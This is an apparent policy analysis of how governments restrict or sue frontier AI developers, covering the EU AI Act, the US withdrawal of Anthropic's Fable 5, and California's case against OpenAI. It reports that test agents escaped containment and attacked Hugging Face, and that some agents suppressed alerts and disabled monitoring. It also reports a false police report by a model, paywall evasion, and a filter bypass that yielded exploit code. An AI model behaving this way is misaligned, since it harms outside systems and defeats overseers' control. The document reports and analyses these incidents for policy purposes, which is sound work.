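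The study is limited evidence about corporations. It covered a small number of families for 20 weeks, and the fine was tiny. It doesn't show that large fines backfire, and the same parents would presumably have come on time if the fine had been 1,000 shekels. Parents who paid the fine also got what they wanted, because the teacher stayed. A developer that pays a fine to the Commission must still comply, and the Commission can fine it again or require it to withdraw the model.

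## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

A fine leaves a developer's model on sale. To protect people from the model itself, a government has to make the developer fix it, restrict who can use it or withdraw it. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. The US government has no statute written for this purpose, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

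### Requests under Article 93

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may make three kinds of request of a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate".

| Request | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|
| 1(a): comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| 1(b): mitigate a risk | An evaluation by the AI Office has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
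| 1(c): restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it | None |

The most drastic request therefore has fewer written conditions than the middle one. EU law requires such measures to be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly withdraw a model over a late training summary. But the courts would have to decide the limits case by case.

The AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a power to block market access, though officials cannot switch off a model themselves. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so few companies will treat one as optional.

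The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new customers, and recalling it means getting it back or disabling it for people who already have it. If the same meanings apply to models, a withdrawal would stop new sales and a recall would also cut off existing users.

Paragraph 1(a) covers the documentation duties in Article 53 and the duty to appoint an EU representative in Article 54, but not the safety duties in Article 55. If a developer releases a frontier model without testing whether it helps people build biological weapons, the Commission can use 1(a) to make the developer complete its paperwork, but not to make it run the test.

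The Commission could evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation under 1(b). But that gives the AI Office's few safety staff the work the developer skipped, and testing a model shows little about whether thieves could steal its weights. The Commission could also indirectly use Article 53, which requires documentation for these models that includes evaluation results, because a developer can't honestly describe results it doesn't have. Or it could restrict the model under 1(c) until the developer has done the tests. That is a severe response to a missing test, but perhaps proportionate if the model is very capable.

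The Commission can still fine a company for breaking Article 55, but the omission makes it harder to order the company to fix the breach. The legislators may have meant 1(b) to be the only way to order safety measures, with a higher bar because officials would be intervening in a company's technical choices.

### Commitments that become binding

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In the hypothetical cyber case, the developer might offer to keep its identity checks and have outsiders attack its filter every three months.

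With a settlement like this, the Commission doesn't have to prove a breach and the provider avoids a finding against it. But other developers learn less about what the law requires, especially since Article 93 doesn't oblige the Commission to publish the commitments. Providers also can't use the procedure to settle a dispute about copyright or a missing training summary.

If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine the company for that alone, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure the Commission requested, and the company offered the commitments itself. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if it also proved that the company had breached Article 55.

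### Interim measures

Evaluations take weeks, and proving a breach takes longer. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 offers a faster route. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It has to meet two conditions:

- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The damage need not have happened yet.
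- The Commission has made a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach. This is a much lower standard than it needs for a fine.

EU competition law sets a stricter test for interim measures than Article 5(3) does, because it requires the damage to be irreparable as well as serious and the measures to have an end date. The Commission has used its competition power cautiously, and the interim measures it imposed on the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 were its first in 18 years.

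The second condition excludes some dangerous models. If hackers find a new way around a model's filter a month after release, the developer may not have broken any rule, and the Commission would have to rely on Article 93. The condition could also make it harder to stop a release, because most of the Act's duties apply to models on the market and a company could argue that it can't have breached them before launch. The clearest breach before release would be failing to notify the Commission that the model had crossed the compute threshold.

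A company could also question whether the Commission has the power to order interim measures. The implementing regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission write rules for evaluations and for fining procedures. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only settles the timing. But an order goes further than a request, and the first company to receive one will probably raise the point in court.

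Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, so the Commission must state its exact reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible. The provider can also ask the EU courts to suspend the measure while they consider its case. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any use of Article 93 or of interim measures.

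### What an order could do in practice

The developer controls the servers that run a model people use through a website or an API, so it can obey an order within hours. It can also take a smaller step, such as blocking one type of request or limiting the model to vetted customers. Because the Commission regulates the EU market, a developer would probably comply with a withdrawal by refusing connections and payments from EU countries. But some users would get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere.

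Attackers can also be outside Europe. If the Commission withdrew the model in the cyber case, a hospital in Milan could no longer use it to find flaws in its own network, but a ransomware group outside the EU could still use it to attack the hospital. For this kind of risk, requesting better filters would probably protect Europeans more than withdrawing the model, because developers usually run the same filters everywhere.

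An order also affects companies that have built the model into their products, even though they did nothing wrong. A legal research tool may stop working overnight, or switch to another model that the tool's makers have never tested. The Commission could reduce the disruption by barring new customers immediately and giving existing ones a month to move, but Article 93 gives these companies no right to a hearing. The order may not cover some of them, because a firm that has retrained a model with more than about a third of the original compute counts as a provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission would have to issue a separate order to that firm.

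If the weights are public, the developer can delete its own download page and ask hosting sites to remove the weights, but it can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights and that controls work only at the right chokepoints. An order against a dangerous open model is therefore most useful before publication. Interim measures matter more for open models than for any other kind, and so do the doubts about whether these measures can apply before launch.

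A model that a company uses only internally is usually not on the EU market, so there is nothing to withdraw. A developer that withdrew a model from sale could also keep using it for its own research. The American order of June 2026 did apply inside the company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The first European restriction on a leading chatbot came at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data immediately. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. A few days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

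The authority did not order OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT, but the company blocked users in Italy because it could not run the service without processing data. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored access on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step asking users to confirm their age.

OpenAI made changes within four weeks of the order. The 15 million euro fine in the same case came in December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order, and OpenAI appealed it. But the quick changes were the easy ones, since a child can get past the age check by claiming to be older.

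The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT to measure how losing it affected users. Their first analysis compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. A later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found that less experienced ones briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Losing a more capable model in 2026, when companies give such models much longer tasks, would presumably disrupt work more.

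### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong filters against hacking requests and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

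The government learned of Amazon's report and asked Anthropic to act. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the weakness or to pull the model, and that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone.

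Anthropic called the finding narrow and said it didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models and found that several could identify the same flaws and that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the order denied attackers very little. The government never published the evidence outsiders would need to compare the two accounts.

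The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the department can send confidentially to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but covered every foreign national. It is also debatable whether answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or source code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best counterargument is that a model's answers can transfer some of its abilities through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on them.

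Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the authority is plausible but doubts that it covers remote use. He points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. He also warns that a control on the weights alone could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problems that worried the government.

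A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June, before a court ruled on the question. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

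These terms resemble commitments under Article 93(3), but they came faster and with fewer safeguards. The Commission would have had to state its reasons and, for an interim measure, show a plausible breach of the AI Act. A filter that someone can bypass doesn't prove a breach, since no developer has made a filter that withstands every attack.

### Voluntary access before release

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Roll Call (2026) reports that developers could then choose to submit these models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The order states that it does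 not require licensing or advance approval.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and that the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad release on 8 July.

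The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The framework excludes open models, although they cannot be recalled after release.

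In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that officials now influence which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licence. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies can't treat a request as a suggestion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

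The evidence for this is two cases within a month, only one of which involved a legal order. No law requires a review before a model is released, and there are no reports of a developer suffering for declining to take part. "Licensing" still fairly describes the companies' position in June and July, when OpenAI limited its launch and waited for approval. In one respect they were worse off than licence applicants, who can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Just Security argued in June that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress. If that is right, a voluntary scheme that companies are afraid to leave may achieve what the administration could not lawfully impose.

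The secrecy could also affect European enforcement. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office might struggle to get access to an American model before its launch.

### Restrictions compared with fines

The main advantage of a restriction is speed, and it also directly reduces what the developer hoped to gain. Take the developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros that gains 200 million by skipping a month of testing. Suppose the new model brings in 40% of its revenue, or about 11 million euros a day. A worldwide shutdown of 19 days would cost it about 208 million, which is more than the gain. If the shutdown covered only the EU, and the EU accounted for a fifth of sales, it would have to last about three months to cost as much. Customers who switch to the company's older models would reduce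 these losses, and customers who leave for good would increase them.

If the regulator instead stops the release on launch day and holds the model until the tests are done, the company loses its head start but is not punished. Even if the regulator catches 60% of attempts to release early and stops each one immediately, the company still has an expected gain of 0.4 × 200, or 80 million euros, from trying. Restrictions prevent harm in the cases that officials notice, but deterring attempts also requires a fine.

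A mistaken restriction also harms users, who cannot recover the weeks they lost, whereas a company can get a wrongful fine back on appeal. Some of the people who lost access to the models were using them to protect networks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 finding in an open letter. Sudden restrictions may also push customers towards Chinese models, though an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks price matters more.

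Political misuse is harder to measure. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court when the letter arrived. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order was mainly another attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. Conner, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The European Commission seems more likely to make the opposite mistake and hesitate even when it has a strong case, because withdrawing a leading American model could start a trade dispute.

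Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. In July, House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

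The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes limits on such powers. The government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have helped Anthropic, since the June controls lasted only 18 days. The written finding might have helped, because the department would have had to explain how Fable 5 could help an attacker in ways that other models on sale could not.

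## How US states have enforced the law, and the case against OpenAI

State officials have to go to court to pull a model from the market, whereas the US Commerce Department did so by letter in June 2026. By early December 2026, no state appeared to have sued a developer under a frontier AI law. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under much older laws on business practices and public nuisances.

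### Who can sue

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. District attorneys and city attorneys, who enforce many of the state's consumer laws, cannot, and neither can customers, competitors or nonprofits.

There are reasons to let only the attorney general enforce the law. Suing over safety takes technical staff and access to confidential filings, and a single office can interpret a new law consistently. The restriction also spares developers private suits over minor paperwork. But if the attorney general is too busy or unwilling to act, nobody else can. The main exception is that whistleblowers protected by SB 53 can sue their employers directly for retaliation.

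From January 2027, New York's attorney general will sue for most penalties under the RAISE Act. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will have some leverage without a lawsuit, because a large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate in the state. Private citizens have no right to sue under the act either.

In California, private plaintiffs may have a way around the restriction. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a plaintiff can treat the breach of almost any other law as an unlawful practice. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a private group sue a supermarket chain under it over cigarette sales to minors, although the criminal statute gave such groups no right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under it. They can win an injunction or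 get their money back, but can't collect penalties.

A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim might meet that test. The developer would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement of SB 53 for the attorney general. No court seems to have decided the question yet.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the best-known accusation under the law, that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in the high-risk category, but the group found no sign that it had added those safeguards before the release.

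OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune, the company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

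The attorney general's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and it does not appear to have taken public action on the complaint since.

OpenAI's defence illustrates how vague wording protects a developer under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called a breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether its clarification changed the framework's meaning or only explained it. If it changed the meaning, SB 53 required a revised framework and a justification, and a paragraph in a safety report is probably not enough. A court would have to look at how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release, and only the attorney general could find that out, by subpoena.

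### The Hugging Face incident and the investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. Hundreds of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after.

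None of these events triggered SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the OpenAI incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Nobody had been hurt, and the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in development, but its definition of the new reportable incidents was also narrow. They would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but not an agent taking over OpenAI's own servers, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal security controls.

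Other states had already begun questioning OpenAI. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served OpenAI with subpoenas.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the state little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, though OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are OpenAI's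 own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Suing also gives the state better access to evidence. Both sides in a California lawsuit must answer written questions, hand over relevant documents and let the other side question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. The state may learn more about the 80 incidents this way than it did from its subpoenas.

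### Why California used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53, so neither of its two claims is for SB 53 penalties. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as one of the "unlawful" practices in its first claim.

The most likely reason for the choice is that SB 53 contains no duty to test models safely. It penalises missing documents, missing incident reports, false statements about catastrophic risk and departures from the developer's own framework. If OpenAI ran dangerous tests in a poorly contained environment but had promised nothing specific about such tests, it would not have broken the statute. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but breaching a policy violates SB 53 only if the policy is part of the published framework. Judging by the GPT-5.3-Codex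 dispute, OpenAI would probably have fought hard over the meaning of each sentence in that framework.

The older Unfair Competition Law also makes it easier to prove that a statement was misleading, and it has no good-faith exemption like SB 53's. The state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on the statement. The law also covers statements made before 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

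SB 53 provides for a fine, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change how it works. Judges can still issue such orders because the legislature made SB 53's duties additional to those in other laws.

OpenAI also signed an agreement with Bonta's office in October 2025 so that he would not oppose its corporate restructuring. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise to prioritise safety among the concessions he won. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises another Politico report, the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Neither claim in the November suit is for breach of this agreement, so the state may be saving that claim for later.

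### The unfair competition claim

The state's first claim has two main parts. One is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tests models. The company had assured them that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure environments that would contain them, and ran experimental sessions under strict control with constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

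OpenAI's own disclosures help California's case. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

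OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that some of the assurances were too vague to mislead anyone. Courts usually treat words like "robust" as ordinary promotion. A claim of constant oversight is easier to test, because it can be checked against the logs. The date of each statement matters too, since a description of the test environment that was accurate in 2025 could have become false by July 2026.

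The other part of the claim concerns the agents' unauthorised access to outside systems, including software repositories, informational websites and Australian government databases. California's computer crime law punishes people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission. No OpenAI employee seems to have ordered the break-ins, so the state would need to persuade the court that a company acts knowingly when it runs agents it knows are likely to break in. If that argument fails, the state can rely on the ban on "unfair" practices, under which courts may weigh a practice's harm against its benefits.

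### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a condition, such as a polluting factory or a blocked road, that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it threatens anything connected to the internet, and that the harm outweighs the testing's social value. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state also alleges that the company impeded Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services.

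California courts have accepted unusual nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies' knowledge mattered a great deal to that ruling. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it is hard for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen one.

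The comparison helps the state less on harm, because lead paint was in a vast number of homes and had poisoned children, while most of the harm from OpenAI's testing is still a risk. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company injures that company, not the community, and that it has since changed its test environments. The state answers that the 80 incidents form a pattern. Courts elsewhere have also refused to extend nuisance law this far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want nuisance law to replace the law on dangerous products.

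### What the state wants, and how violations add up

California is asking for injunctions, the return of money that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has not yet named.

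Reaching $100 million would take 40,000 penalties of $2,500 each. If the court held both OpenAI entities responsible for the same acts, 20,000 violations would be enough. The statute does not define what counts as one violation in a case like this, so the total depends largely on how the court counts them.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum, one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | About 80 | $200,000 |
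| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each misleading statement that reached someone in California (invented figure) | 40,000 | $100 million |
| The same, with a larger audience (invented figure) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

Counting violations by incident produces a trivial penalty, so large penalties depend on counting the misleading statements. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, such as a brochure, or about $344 million in total. In 2022 an appeals court reduced the total to $302 million, for about 242,000 violations. It struck out the penalties for sales conversations because there was no evidence of what the salespeople had said.

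OpenAI's position differs from a device maker's because brochures for doctors are meant to sell a product, while few people choose a chatbot after reading how the company isolates its test agents. Judges must also consider how serious and deliberate the violations were and what the defendant can afford. A penalty in the billions therefore seems unlikely. Still, 40,000 Californians could plausibly have read OpenAI's safety pages, and a 100-million-dollar penalty based on that number would equal the maximum for 100 violations of SB 53.

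The injunction could matter more than the money. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reports that the state wants the court to force OpenAI to change its business practices. Bonta wants an order that makes OpenAI test and develop its models safely, but the order must be specific enough for the company to tell whether it is complying. A workable order might require independent checks of test environments, live monitoring of agents and prompt reports of every escape. This would set a legal minimum standard for OpenAI's testing, which SB 53 does not do, but it would not bind other developers.

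Such an order could take many years. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A settlement with OpenAI could bring changes much sooner, and companies under investigation often agree to new practices without admitting fault.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. He said it had also adopted a framework in September under which it would lean towards disclosing incidents even when their importance was unclear. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

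The company is right that others have had similar failures. In a separate lawsuit, advocacy groups describe an Anthropic model that sent a false report to Philadelphia police and another that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. But a defendant can't usually escape liability by showing that competitors did the same. Because the whole industry knew of the problem, it was also foreseeable, which supports the state's case.

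OpenAI has a better argument about incentives. Much of the evidence against it comes from its own disclosures, so other companies watching the case may conclude that publishing less is safer. The state would reply that OpenAI misled the public first and then withheld the rest. Which account is more accurate depends on what OpenAI left out of its answers to the subpoenas, which the court has not yet examined. No judge has ruled on any of the allegations.

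### Suits by nonprofits and other states

Four days before Bonta filed his case, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, in the same San Francisco court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the suit aims to halt further development.

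This suit tests how far private groups can go without the attorney general. The groups must first show that they lost money or property. They have a chance, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time and money to respond to an unfair practice. Their request for a freeze on five companies' research is a bigger obstacle. A judge can order a company to stop a particular practice, but courts often decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle broad economic policy, which the freeze would do.

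Other states also rely on general law, mostly to protect users of chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases concern a product already on the market, so they offer little guidance on how a developer should test an unreleased model.

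### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress could override any of the state AI laws, as the Trump administration has wanted since 2025. In May of that year, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency to which Congress has given the power, or a court ruling.

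The Federal Communications Commission had already asked in September 2025 whether state AI laws obstruct telecommunications services. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general argue that the agency has no authority over information services such as AI, and so cannot override state laws on them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

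The administration's main argument is that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, hurt small firms most and help China. It also argues that a state shouldn't regulate a product that people use nationwide. A draft of the executive order, leaked in November 2025, dismissed SB 53 as burdensome and based on speculation about catastrophic risk, a criticism that has been harder to make since the summer of 2026.

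State officials reply that they receive consumers' complaints first and can respond faster than Congress, which has passed no general law on frontier AI. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general made a similar case to Congress in November 2025. Overriding state laws without a federal standard to replace them would leave developers with voluntary commitments, such as the nonbinding agreement the White House organised with major AI companies after the summer's incidents.

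The administration's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. New York's law follows California's closely, so a developer can use nearly the same framework in both states. But Illinois requires audits, so a developer now has to meet the strictest version of each rule. The complaint will have more force if ten more states each add one demand.

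States defending these laws in court have a useful precedent in a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling that let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The RAISE Act should also be easier to defend because it covers only models with a link to New York. xAI raised other objections in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give up trade secrets. A developer could make the same free speech argument against SB 53, but the trade secrets argument would be weaker because SB 53 lets developers redact them.

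In early December 2026 SB 53 was still in force and Congress had not passed an override. The most relevant proposal was still the House discussion draft to block state laws on AI model development, and its sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress. Such a law would probably threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than it would threaten California's case against OpenAI, which the state brought under laws that apply to every business. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 made an exception for laws of that kind.

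## Whether enforcement changes what companies do

California's case against OpenAI and the European Commission's August requests are too recent to show whether enforcement changes how AI developers behave. Regulators of pollution, privacy and digital platforms have a longer record, and economists and criminologists have measured parts of it, although the quality of the evidence varies considerably.

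### Studies of corporate crime

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which pools 80 results from 58 studies of how governments try to deter corporate crime. It groups the results by whether they concern laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, or combinations of measures.

Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining regular inspections with cooperation or education for the industry. They compare this mix to "responsive regulation", an approach associated with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher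 measures if a company doesn't respond.

However, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime prevention methods, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective", based on a 2014 review by largely the same researchers. That review pooled 5 studies of laws, 18 of regulatory policies and 10 of punitive sanctions, and found no significant effect on companies for any of the three.

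All 33 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared companies at a single point in time. This can hide a real effect of enforcement, because regulators tend to inspect and fine the companies that cause trouble. Heavily inspected companies may therefore have more violations than others even if the inspections work.

The data are also thin. Schell‐Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, point out that the United States has no national database of corporate offences like the one for street crime, and that most research describes individual scandals. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the 2016 meta-analysis as diligent but noted that the available studies were limited for most of its tests. The meta-analysis supports using several measures together, but gives little indication of how large an effect to expect.

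### How one fine affected other paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, avoided the problem with snapshots by following the same 217 large American pulp and paper mills through monthly records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had legal limits on two kinds of water pollution and had to report its own discharges. Over the period, regulators in 23 jurisdictions carried out 2,132 inspections, took 44 formal actions without a fine, such as notices of non-compliance, and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

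In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two thirds across the whole state. Most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, because the fine showed other mills that the regulator was willing to punish. Reputation alone accounted for a fall of 64%, and the extra effect on the fined mill raised it only to 67%. In the second year, the reputation effect shrank to about 27%.

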